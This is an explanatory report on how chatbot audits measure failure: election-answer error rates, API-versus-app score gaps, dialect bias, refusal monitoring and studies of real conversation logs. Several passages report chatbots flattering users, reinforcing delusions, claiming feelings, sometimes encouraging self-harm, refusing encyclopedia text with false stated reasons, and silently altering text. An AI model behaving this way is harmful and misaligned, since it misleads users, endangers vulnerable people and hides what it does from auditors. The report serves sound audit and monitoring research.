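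NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a narrower test of whether chatbots repeat claims it has already shown to be false. In August 2025 the ten leading chatbots repeated such claims in response to 35% of its prompts, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). NewsGuard presented each chatbot with ten false claims, each phrased as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to spread it. That makes 30 prompts per chatbot, so repeating one claim in response to all three versions would add 10 percentage points to a chatbot's rate.

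The share of prompts that drew a false claim rose from 18% to 35% partly because the chatbots stopped refusing to answer. In August 2024 they gave no answer to 31% of the prompts, and a year later they answered every one. Among answered prompts, the share with a false claim rose from about 26% to 35%. Correct debunkings also rose, from 51% to 65% of all prompts. These results are mixed for a reader who wants answers, but much worse for one who wants chatbots to stay silent when unsure.

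Forum AI's May 2026 study shows how much a failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Its researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about politics, healthcare, foreign affairs and other news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". More than half of the election answers therefore failed only because graders objected to their bias or sources.

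### Why the rates disagree

One set of answers can produce several failure rates. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), Schaul and Duncan of the Washington Post had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 of the guides. 48% didn't name the address's congressional district. Of those that did, 22% named the wrong one. So about 11% of all guides named the wrong district, and 59% either named the wrong district or named none. Any of these four figures could be reported as the failure rate.

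*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong "at rates as high as 48 percent". In the Post's own account, 48% is the share of guides that named no district. A missing district is a gap in a voter guide, but unlike a wrong district, it can't lead anyone to research the wrong candidates. The ranking of chatbots also depends on whether a missing district counts as an error. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity gave the fewest wrong districts because they usually gave none.

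| Audit | What counted as a fault | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| States United, late 2025 | Factual error | 6.9% (Google AI), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United, early 2026 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |
| Innovating for the Public Good, October 2026, in McQue | Outdated or inaccurate voting information | 13.9% |
| The same answers | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Washington Post, October 2026, in Schaul and Duncan | Wrong district, among guides that named one | 22% |
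| NewsGuard, August 2025, in The Next Web | Repeating a known false claim | 35% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, in Bloomberg | At least one factual error in an election answer | Nearly 36% |
| European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025 | At least one significant problem | 45% |
| Forum AI, May 2026, in Bloomberg | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The choice of questions affects the results as much as the definition does. The date of a state's primary is easy to find, since many websites give it. Listing every race for one address is harder, because the chatbot has to find the right districts and then the right candidates for each. NewsGuard's prompts are harder still, because it chooses false claims that are already circulating and words some of its prompts to mislead. Its 35% figure is a sensible measure of how well chatbots resist falsehoods, but a poor estimate of how often they get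 ordinary news questions wrong. Even modest changes in wording can affect the answers. Researchers at MIT put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day during the 2024 campaign, and Fortune (2025) reports that the answers were sensitive to steering.

The date of a test matters because both the systems and the web change. The Post traced ChatGPT's wrong district for Burke County, Georgia, to a small website with AI-generated content that ChatGPT had cited. The site's owner corrected the error after the Post got in touch. Amazon paused its Alexa assistant's ability to make voter guides, and OpenAI also appeared to change how ChatGPT responded to such requests. Repeating the test in November would probably have produced different results, partly because the first test had led to changes.

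Comparisons between audits are risky. ChatGPT's error rate was 8.2% in the first round by States United, 0% in the second, and about 10% in the October study for Innovating for the Public Good. That could mean ChatGPT improved and then got worse, or equally that the October testers asked harder questions or graded more strictly. The best evidence of a trend comes from one team asking the same questions in the same way. Even the two States United rounds differed, because the second covered fewer states.

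### From wrong answers to misled voters

In the October study, testers put these questions to these seven products, and 13.9% of the answers that month were outdated or inaccurate. Anthropic and Microsoft can learn from this that their products had a problem with voting questions, and an election office can learn which topics to explain more clearly. The result doesn't show that chatbots misled 13.9% of the voters who used them, or even 5.9%. The 5.9% figure reflects the graders' judgement of what an error could lead to, and the testers didn't observe anyone miss a deadline.

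A researcher estimating how many people an error misled would need to know how many asked the question, which depends on the question mix, and what they did with the answer. Some would have checked it. The Post found that the chatbots usually warned that their guides could be wrong or pointed to official tools, but often below a long and partly incorrect answer. ChatGPT and Claude also add a separate link to a trusted partner's website below many election answers. Jevin West, who co-founded the University of Washington's Center for an Informed Public, told Schaul and Duncan that such warnings have limited effect because people tend to trust answers from a chatbot or Google.

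Studying people directly can answer part of this. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, examined whether people in Britain used AI to learn about politics and tested how using it affected their knowledge of key issues. A study like this can find that people end up better informed despite errors in some answers, because most of what they read was correct. It can also miss the rare voter who is given a wrong date and doesn't vote as a result.

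## Does a test result hold for other users and later dates?

Anthropic raised a problem that affects most chatbot tests when it objected that the October audit of voting answers had partly used the API. Testers reach a system by one route, from a few accounts, over a few days or weeks, but their readers want to know what the app will tell them on their own phones today.

### From the API to the app

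Researchers mostly use the API, because it is faster and cheaper. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user or agree too readily. In 96% of those studies, the researchers mainly used APIs.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues measured how much this choice matters. Between March and May 2026, they put the same questions to seven systems (two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini) through both the API and the company's website. The questions came from nine benchmarks, standard question sets with an agreed scoring method. Six test general ability, and the researchers cut these from 28,659 questions to the 858 most informative because websites are slow to query. The other three test social bias, factual knowledge and sycophancy. The researchers ran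 every question five times through the API and five times through the website.

They also tried to keep everything except the route the same. They turned off memory and chat history, started a new chat for each question, and disabled web search in ChatGPT and Claude. Gemini has no switch for web search, so they told it in the prompt not to search. An update might have reached one route before the other, so their software waited until every session was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds. They stripped the formatting from the websites' answers and scored both sets the same way.

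| Benchmark | What it tests | API score | Website score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resisting common misconceptions | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande | Working out whom or what a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
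| BBQ | Avoiding social stereotypes | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA | Avoiding sycophancy | 79.1% | 67.2% |

API scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher than website scores (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems did worse on the website, by 1.9 to 4.6 points. The websites were also less consistent. Two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API.

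The sycophancy test accounts for more than a third of the average gap between the API and the website. It uses disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The model reads each dispute twice, once as the original poster told it and once from the other person's side. If it sides with the narrator both times, it has contradicted itself by agreeing with whoever is asking. Claude Haiku 4.5 avoided this in 72.6% of disputes through the API but only 44.2% on the website. Without this test, the average gap would be about 2.4 points.

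That is still enough to change which system scores higher. On the test of social stereotypes, GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API. On the website it did worse, scoring 90.8% to GPT-5.3 Instant's 93.9%.

Testers would have little need of the website if they could copy its settings into the API. Wang, Baumann and colleagues added publicly circulating system prompts to the API. Its answers became nearly as inconsistent as the website's, but the gap in accuracy hardly changed. Changing how randomly the model picks its words made no significant difference in any of eight trials, and changing how much it reasons before answering made a difference in one of eight. The circulating prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, so the real ones might close more of the gap.

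The websites may also run slightly different models than the API. Companies don't generally reveal which exact version produced an answer, so the researchers had to match each website to the API model with the closest name. Some of the 3.4 points could therefore come from differences between models rather than the route. Outsiders can't tell whether they do, and in either case the API score is a poor guide to the website. The study also used only paid accounts, and free ones could show a different gap.

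The gap between website and API results varies in direction, so testers cannot correct for it by subtracting a constant. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the Chinese system DeepSeek, using the same kind of Reddit disputes. Sycophancy was generally more common on the websites, but DeepSeek sided with both narrators in 43% of disputes on its website and 82.3% through the API. Results also depend on how sycophancy is defined. Both studies use the same benchmark's definition, and Klem and Peters note that Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on another benchmark and the least on this one.

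Results from the API and the app can differ in opposite directions for two models from the same company. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis and colleagues ran 20-turn conversations in which another model played a user caught up in a conspiracy theory, a manic episode or pseudo-science. Research assistants pasted the messages into ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour (such as flattery and reinforcing delusions) through the API as in the app, while GPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. OpenAI's documentation presented these API versions as a way to test how the app's models behave. The exact sizes of the gaps between API and app are uncertain because there were only 14 conversations per model and route, and graders agreed only moderately.

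The gap between a model's API and web answers can also change over time. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) scored how far models endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 74.8 through the API and 71.7 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the web score had fallen sharply towards zero. Testers who need the API's speed would do well to repeat a sample of their questions in the app on the same days and publish both results.

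### From one user to another

People using the same app write differently, and a system may understand some of them better than others. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested this on Rufus, the shopping assistant in Amazon's app, in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*.

The researchers started with example questions that Amazon had published, such as whether a coffee maker is easy to clean. They kept the standard American English versions and used software called Multi-VALUE to rewrite each question into African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They then made the questions progressively less tidy by removing capital letters, then removing punctuation, and finally adding typing errors. They entered the resulting 720 prompts in the app by hand, clearing the chat history after each one. They marked whether Rufus's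 response showed uncertainty (for instance, by asking for clarification) and whether its answer was wrong.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to prompts in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to prompts in standard American English. Typing errors made the problem worse. African American and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" In 25 of 36 cases (69%) where a prompt about a specific product left out the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. When the same questions included the verb, it answered incorrectly in 6 of 108 cases (6%). This finding is specific enough that Amazon could use it to train the system to handle the missing verb.

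Earlier dialect tests often used existing text, including a collection of tweets in African American English with "translations" into standard English. Harvey and colleagues found that in over 10% of pairs, the original had more swear words than the translation. A model that responded badly to the originals might have been reacting to the swearing. Generating prompts with software avoids that problem, but the software left many of the Chicano English prompts identical to the standard ones, so this audit could hardly have detected a problem for Chicano English speakers. The researchers also point out that rewritten prompts can show bias against text in a dialect, but showing bias against the people who use it requires prompts from real speakers.

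Typing 720 prompts into a phone is slow, so Harvey and colleagues also tested a copy of Rufus. They made it by giving GPT-4o mini a system prompt that somebody had posted online as Rufus's, then used code to send it 1,620 prompts. On the prompts that both received, the copy and the real Rufus matched more than 90% of the time on whether the response was unsure. The copy also did worse with minority dialects.

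Agreement of 90% can occur by chance. If two unrelated systems were each unsure in 5% of answers, they would agree about 90% of the time, because both would usually be sure. The copy also lacked Amazon's product pages, so the researchers couldn't use it to test whether answers were correct. They advise against relying on a copy when testers don't know the underlying model and the system prompt, which was the case with Rufus. Even a good copy can leave out a part that matters. Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot uses a calculator for arithmetic, and a copy without one would make mistakes that pupils never see.

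Memory and past chats add differences that no rewording of the prompt can reproduce. Wang, Ho and Koyejo had 800 people question their own chatbots. On one of the two medical exam questions, the participants collectively received all four possible answers, including some that the API had not given. The researchers had picked questions that the API already answered inconsistently, so the result is better evidence that answers can vary this much between users than of how often they do.

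Recruiting hundreds of people is expensive, so the same team also tried simulated users, or sock puppets. They gave the model either a stranger's earlier conversations or a short profile of an imaginary person, then asked it 514 exam questions. One model's score varied across ten simulated users by about 3.7 points, the gap between first and fifth place on a public leaderboard.

Simulated users may still be a poor match for real ones. The imaginary profiles generally produced more varied recommendations than the real accounts did. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) also finds that when a language model plays a person from a fixed description, its behavior varies far less between situations than a real person's does. It behaves almost the same in every situation, so a simulated "anxious voter" might also be anxious about recipes.

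Simulation does have one clear advantage, which is that testers can change a single fact about a user. Real users of different ages also behave differently, so a comparison between them can't separate a system's response to age from its response to behaviour. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, solved this on the social network X. They wrote 14 personas and ran 80 accounts for each, with a language model deciding what to like and whom to follow. Accounts with the same persona followed the same instructions, but some showed X a different age, gender or location. For each persona, the effect of age is then:

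effect of age = average result with the changed age − average result with the original age

Averaged over all personas, these changes had almost no effect on what X showed. But within single personas, significant effects were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in both directions. An audit that finds no average difference between older and younger users can therefore miss groups that a system treats differently. The study examined a social feed, but the same design would work for chatbots. Testers could give two accounts identical conversations and change only the stated location.

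### From one date to the next

Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an August run of the same 14 scenarios under the same API name. In August the model showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour (such as pushing back or suggesting outside help). By October the ratio had roughly reversed, so the August result no longer described the model available under that name.

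Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a monitoring program, to catch such changes. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia articles on the 421 topics and fixed the version of each, so that later edits couldn't affect the results. About every two weeks, the program prompts GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each article, using both English and Chinese articles for DeepSeek. It also runs the articles through OpenAI's separate moderation filter. A model should rarely have reason to refuse to repeat encyclopedia text, so a change in refusals suggests that something in the system has changed.

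Average refusal rates between July and September 2025 ranged from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the article's length, compared with 5% of GPT-5's, so the gap in rates doesn't show that GPT-5 was three times as open about social issues. If those shares hold for the whole period, the two models refused for other reasons at almost the same rate, a little over 1%. But the stated reason may not be the real one. A GPT-4.1 refusal described an article on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long to repeat, yet the model repeated a longer one on more than 380 occasions over the monitoring period.

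Overall averages also hide sudden shifts, which the program was built to find. On 18 August 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 20% of the articles on Israel's global image, and by 1 September it refused 60%. GPT-5 and the moderation filter showed no such rise. Around 2 September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%, and about a week later GPT-4.1's reached 30%.

These percentages come from very few articles. The 20% for abortion represents two articles, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". AI Watchman normally asks for each article only once per round, so the researchers repeated some requests 100 times to check whether chance could explain the rise. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated article. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that article in the regular round. So the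 refusals were real, and a single request per round can miss them. The researchers had not run the 100-request test before the rise, so its exact size is uncertain.

The Texas bill on abortion medication passed on 3 September. That timing is a reason to ask OpenAI what happened, but it is weak evidence that the bill caused the change. AI Watchman follows 52 categories across five sets of results, so 260 lines could jump in any round. Some will jump by chance or after a routine update, and most political subjects will have a news story that fits the timing. GPT-5's refusals mentioned medical instructions and dosages, so a general tightening of rules on medicines could have produced the same pattern. The team could have tested that explanation by also tracking articles on other prescription drugs. Only OpenAI's internal records could show who changed what, and why.

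AI Watchman can also miss silent refusals, in which a model summarises the article, cuts out a passage or stops halfway without saying that it is refusing. The program searches answers for phrases such as "I can't repeat", and the list had to be rewritten when GPT-5 arrived. In one case, DeepSeek replaced a text about Taiwan with a statement that the island is an "inalienable part of China". Dai and colleagues studied silent refusals separately but left them out of the published rates. They found them increasingly common in newer models, so a falling refusal rate could mean that a model has become more open or only that it refuses less explicitly. Because the model is supposed to return a known text, comparing its answer with that text word for word would catch many silent refusals, though someone would still have to separate them from harmless shortening.

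The results also come from APIs. To estimate what a ChatGPT user would see, AI Watchman counts an article as blocked if either the GPT model refuses it or the moderation filter flags it. This is a reasonable approximation, but the API and the app differ, so ChatGPT users may not have seen the same abortion refusals that week.

### Keeping a permanent record

Metaxa and Engler argue that projects like AI Watchman should become permanent. Economists and education researchers have long relied on surveys that question the same people year after year. Metaxa and Engler want an equivalent for AI systems, with the same questions asked daily or weekly across many systems, places and languages. A continuous record would show when a change began and whether it also appeared in rival products. It would also let researchers study effects that nobody had thought to look for. If turnout fell unexpectedly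 in one state, they could look up what chatbots had been telling people there about voting.

The main obstacle is money. One round of AI Watchman costs about $10 for DeepSeek, $55 for GPT-4.1 and $150 to $210 for GPT-5. Weekly rounds with one request per article would cost between $11,180 and $14,300 a year, which a university department could afford. With the 15 to 25 repeats that Metaxa and Engler recommend, they would cost roughly $170,000 to $360,000, not including salaries or other companies' models. It would be cheaper to make one request per article each round and repeat requests only where the results appear to have changed, as Dai and colleagues did with abortion, but this would miss some smaller changes.

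More funding alone wouldn't make the same monitoring possible on the apps. Wang, Baumann and colleagues limited themselves to 1,200 questions a day. At that pace, one pass through the 3,121 articles would take nearly three days, and 15 passes would take about 39. Monitoring the apps permanently would require a much shorter list of questions or the companies' cooperation.

Metaxa and Engler suggest several possible backers for monitoring. AI companies could offer researchers cheaper access, and foundations and universities could share one monitoring system. In the United States, the National Science Foundation could fund the work under a future administration, or a technology regulator could take it on if Congress created one. But companies can withdraw access, as social media platforms did, grants run out, and people would suspect the motives of a government that monitored political answers.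 Shared university infrastructure with several funders looks like the most practical start, because no single backer could end it.

A company could adjust its models to a permanent list of questions if it knew what they were. AI Watchman publishes its articles and code, which lets others check the work but also makes such adjustment possible. There is no evidence that any company has done this. A monitor could guard against it by keeping some questions private and comparing the results on the public and private sets.

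### What an audit report should state

Nobody can check or repeat the claim that "ChatGPT gets 10% of questions about mail ballots wrong." To make it usable, the testers would need to report how they ran the test, for example that they put 40 questions to ChatGPT's website 20 times each, between 5 and 9 October, from an internet address in Ohio, using new free accounts with memory turned off. They would also need to give the model name that the site displayed and say whether web search was on.

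A test report should state the route, account, place, date, version and repeats. "ChatGPT" is too vague for the route, because it could mean the website, the phone app or a model behind the API. The account details should include the subscription, the language and any earlier chats. Place matters because a search tool may fetch local pages. Every answer should have a time stamp, since a system can change halfway through a test. For repeats, readers need both the number of different questions and the total number of answers.

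Version is the hardest of the six to record accurately. Testers can copy the name on the screen, and the dated identifier if they use the API, but they can't confirm which model answered. They should say so and publish every answer in full. If a later test gives a different result, others can then grade both sets of answers by the same rules and see whether the system changed or only the grading did.

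## What do real private conversations add?

In an audit, the testers choose the questions, and many audits stop after one answer. Real conversations show what people ask on their own and what happens dozens of messages into a conversation. Companies hold nearly all of these conversations. Outsiders have gathered samples ranging from a few dozen transcripts to several million, but every collection method misses some users.

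### How outsiders obtain conversations

Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. For ChatGPT users, this includes their conversation history, and OpenAI also lets people in other countries export theirs. Some users then agree to give the file to researchers, a practice known as data donation.

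Unlike a screenshot, the exported file records the time of each message, the model used and the tools the system called. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* used this information to trace ChatGPT's saved memories to the messages that triggered them. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) collected exports from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, removed personal details from the prompts and sent the prompts again as test questions. With this method, auditors don't have to guess how people word their prompts.

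Most people who could donate their chat histories don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on an earlier study of ChatGPT users recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Of 2,884 participants, 767 (27%) completed that study and donated their history. A follow-up with the 767 produced 425 histories, or 15% of the original group. People who discuss a bankruptcy or an affair with a chatbot may be the most likely to drop out, but nobody can check because they leave no data.

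Conversations that users have shared are easier to collect. Chatbots let users publish a conversation as a web page, and Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, searched the Internet Archive for the addresses of these pages. They collected 142,808 conversations from ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude, although only 946 came from Claude. The users weren't writing for researchers, but they chose afterwards what to share and probably favoured impressive, useful or funny answers.

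The toxicity figures are a partial check on whether people share their more presentable chats. An OpenAI filter flagged 2.9% of users' messages in ShareChat, against 6.05% in WildChat, an older dataset of conversations that users had agreed to let researchers record. That gap may reflect what people choose to share, but the rate in another older dataset, LMSYS-Chat-1M, was 3.08%, so WildChat may be unusual.

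Browser extensions are a third route. ShareGPT collected ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish through a Chrome extension, and volunteers contribute to ShareLM through a plug-in. Both attract people interested enough in chatbots to install a tool for them, and are unlikely to capture much from phone apps.

WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M came from free chatbots. WildChat's creators ran a website on top of OpenAI's models, open to people who agreed to be recorded. LMSYS-Chat-1M holds a million conversations with 25 models, from a demonstration site and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. For a time these were the main public record of how people talk to chatbots. Their users knew they were being recorded and used a plain interface without the features of the commercial apps. They also rarely came back. In a version of WildChat with 2.6 million users, about 95% had just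 one conversation.

### Three hundred long histories

Donated exports can show how one person's use changes over years. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues recruited 300 people through Prolific, half in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and received $5 for donating them. The histories contain about 138,000 conversations and 825,000 exchanges (a prompt and its answer), from December 2022 to January 2026.

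The researchers used GPT-4o to label each conversation by topic and each exchange by the role the user gave ChatGPT. Health was the most common topic, at 10.1% of conversations, followed by finance at 9.4%. Programming's share of conversations was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with GPT-3.5, while health's share was a third higher. In May 2024, around 40% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month, and by mid-2025 nearly 70% did. Even then, companionship made up only 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges.

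The share of conversations in which the user took up a suggestion from ChatGPT rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This striking result is less solid than it looks. A conversation counts if the user takes up even one suggestion, so longer conversations would raise the share even if each suggestion was no more persuasive than before. The shift in topics could also come partly from new users with different interests. GPT-4o's topic labels matched the human ones only 70% of the time, in a sample that people also found hard to label.

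The 100-conversation requirement means that the study describes committed users. For comparison, the researchers found 837 people in WildChat who met the same requirement. A sample of 300 of them averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, while the donors averaged 6.0. An audit limited to one question therefore tests only the opening of many real conversations.

### Conversations that went wrong

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of reported psychological harm from chatbots. It covers nineteen people who reported such harm or whose relatives did. The researchers found some of them through a public survey and others through the Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation. Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Know More About How AI Is Affecting Mental Health* reports that the organisation's founder became interested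 in such cases after his uncle grew convinced that ChatGPT was sentient.

The logs contain 391,562 messages, far too many to read closely. The researchers read samples, wrote definitions of 28 kinds of message, and had Google's Gemini look for each kind in all the messages. They then checked 560 of its labels by hand, and Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters on 77.9% of them.

The chatbots implied in 21.2% of their messages that they were conscious or had feelings, and in 37.5% they attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation typically went on more than twice as long as it did after other messages. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already deeply involved may be more likely to express romantic interest.

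The researchers also confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%.

Simulations have trouble matching the length of real conversations. Kirgis and colleagues tested chatbots with invented delusional users over 20 turns, whereas some people in these logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. But the logs can't be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are, because the team studying them left out any that showed no sign of delusion. The team also had no comparison group of people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well. The chats it could match to a model were mostly with GPT-4o, which ChatGPT no longer offers.

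*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses donated transcripts to study companion apps, where people return to the same artificial character for friendship or romance. Users of Character.AI and Replika had donated 553 transcripts. The researchers removed very short ones and role-play unconnected to the user's own life, which left 145. They added 386 transcripts from a separate study in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks.

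They then sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress or a request for help, and the chatbots' replies into seven, and estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 30 percentage points more likely than Replika to offer practical help, and 25 points more likely than Character.AI. Replika tended to ask a question. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer follow-up questions.

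These differences reflect the samples as much as the products. The companion users chose which transcripts to share, and the GPT-4.1 users were in an experiment. Character.AI's users also write its characters' personalities, and the transcripts don't include those instructions, so an unhelpful reply may be following a user's instructions.

### How a company reads a million chats

Donated conversations don't reveal the overall mix of questions users ask, because donors are not a random sample of users. Companies can estimate that mix from their logs. People still read some of the messages. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. Companies rely on language models for a view of all their traffic.

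The best-documented tool is Anthropic's Clio, which the company now calls Anthropic Insights. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how it works. If a user asks Claude for help with a letter to her landlord about mould, a small model reads the conversation and writes a short description without her name or address, perhaps "asks for help writing a housing complaint". A second program turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.

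Clio drops any group with too few conversations or users, for example fewer than 50 conversations. A larger model reads a sample of the descriptions in each remaining group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary. Another model grades the summary for privacy from 1 to 5, and 3 or more is acceptable. Analysts see only the summaries and the size of each group. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that the company's employees get no access to raw conversations through the tool.

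The mix of topics depends heavily on the product. In an early list of Clio's top categories for Claude, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, web and mobile app development came first with 10.4%. Among the ChatGPT donors, health came first with almost the same share.

### What the published rates say

Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) used the tool on 250,000 conversations from a single week and has the most useful recent figures for anyone auditing election answers. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations on Claude's consumer app touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Elections or voting came up in 0.51%, and about 0.002% violated the company's election rules.

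Claude data from April and May put politics at around 0.5% of US conversations. The October figure is about eleven times as high, but its category is much broader and includes help with government services. Interest in politics may have grown before the midterms, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

These figures can be used to estimate how many real conversations are affected by a failure that outsiders have measured. The October audit of voting answers found that Claude was wrong or out of date on one question in three. If every conversation about elections had included one such question, about 0.17% of all US conversations, or one in 590, would have contained a wrong or outdated answer. The real share is probably much lower, because many of those users were asking about candidates or the news rather than deadlines. Anthropic could work it out by counting questions about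 voting rules separately.

The smallest percentage, 0.002%, is also the least certain. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, it would represent only five of them, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.0006% to 0.005% because of chance alone.

Mental health figures differ even more, mainly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
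| OpenAI, October 2025 | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week | 0.07% of users |
| OpenAI, in epocrates | Messages with such signs | 0.01% of messages |
| Analysis of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, in epocrates | A real person seeking help for a psychological problem | 0.21% of conversations |
| Anthropic, in Moore and colleagues | Emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% of conversations |
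| Karnam and colleagues | Mental health as the main topic | 5.7% of conversations |

OpenAI's per-user and per-message figures are compatible, since a user who shows signs of mania in one message may send hundreds of others about homework. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% of users was about 560,000 people. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal intent each week.

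Those figures describe the users, not how well ChatGPT answered them. In its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, an update had led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's own standards.

Company statistics and outside tests can also measure entirely different things. In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites Reuters, teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. On the same day the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported the results of tests on accounts it had set up as teenagers' accounts. When conversations turned to suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, alerts to parents often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that most of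 the tests might have finished before the parental controls became active, and Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to take effect. Figures on time spent can't settle that dispute or show how many teenagers have conversations about these subjects.

Outsiders can't check any of these company rates, because they would need to read some of the conversations to see whether the labels are right. Moore and colleagues could do that with their logs. Gemini had flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and people who read them confirmed 82. So 38% of the flags were wrong, even after several rounds of improving the instructions. A published rate based on a similar labeller could be far too high, or too low if the labeller misses euphemisms.

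### Outside questions, company answers

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that year with three outside teams, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Each team wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 logged conversations from April and May. The researchers received categories and counts but no conversations. Anthropic could review their write-ups for privacy, dangerous information, trade secrets and accuracy, but had no other say over what they published.

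The Stanford team found that in over half of conversations, people gave Claude a consequential task, one that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves. Outside auditors could not have found this, no matter how many prompts they sent.

Claude answers the researchers' questions about each conversation, and a badly worded question produces misleading categories that nobody can catch, because nobody can read the chats. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could read the originals. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and some questions that had worked there failed on Claude's own traffic. Anthropic removed the results of one Oxford question because it suspected a wording error.

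Anthropic recommends against using open-ended categories to estimate how often harm occurs. Its *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one in every conversation. For example, it can label an ordinary answer about the law "uncredentialed legal advice". Questions with fixed answers, including "nothing notable", are better suited to estimating harm. In earlier tests, the categories failed to describe about 3% of conversations clearly, but those tests covered topics, not judgements about behaviour or emotions.

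The pilot also excluded business and API customers, so it covered only part of Claude's use. Anthropic chose partners it already knew and trusted. Anthropic also withheld or edited categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, which affected less than 5% of the conversations it reviewed in each study. These choices are reasonable for a first attempt, though choosing partners this way might have excluded critics of the company.

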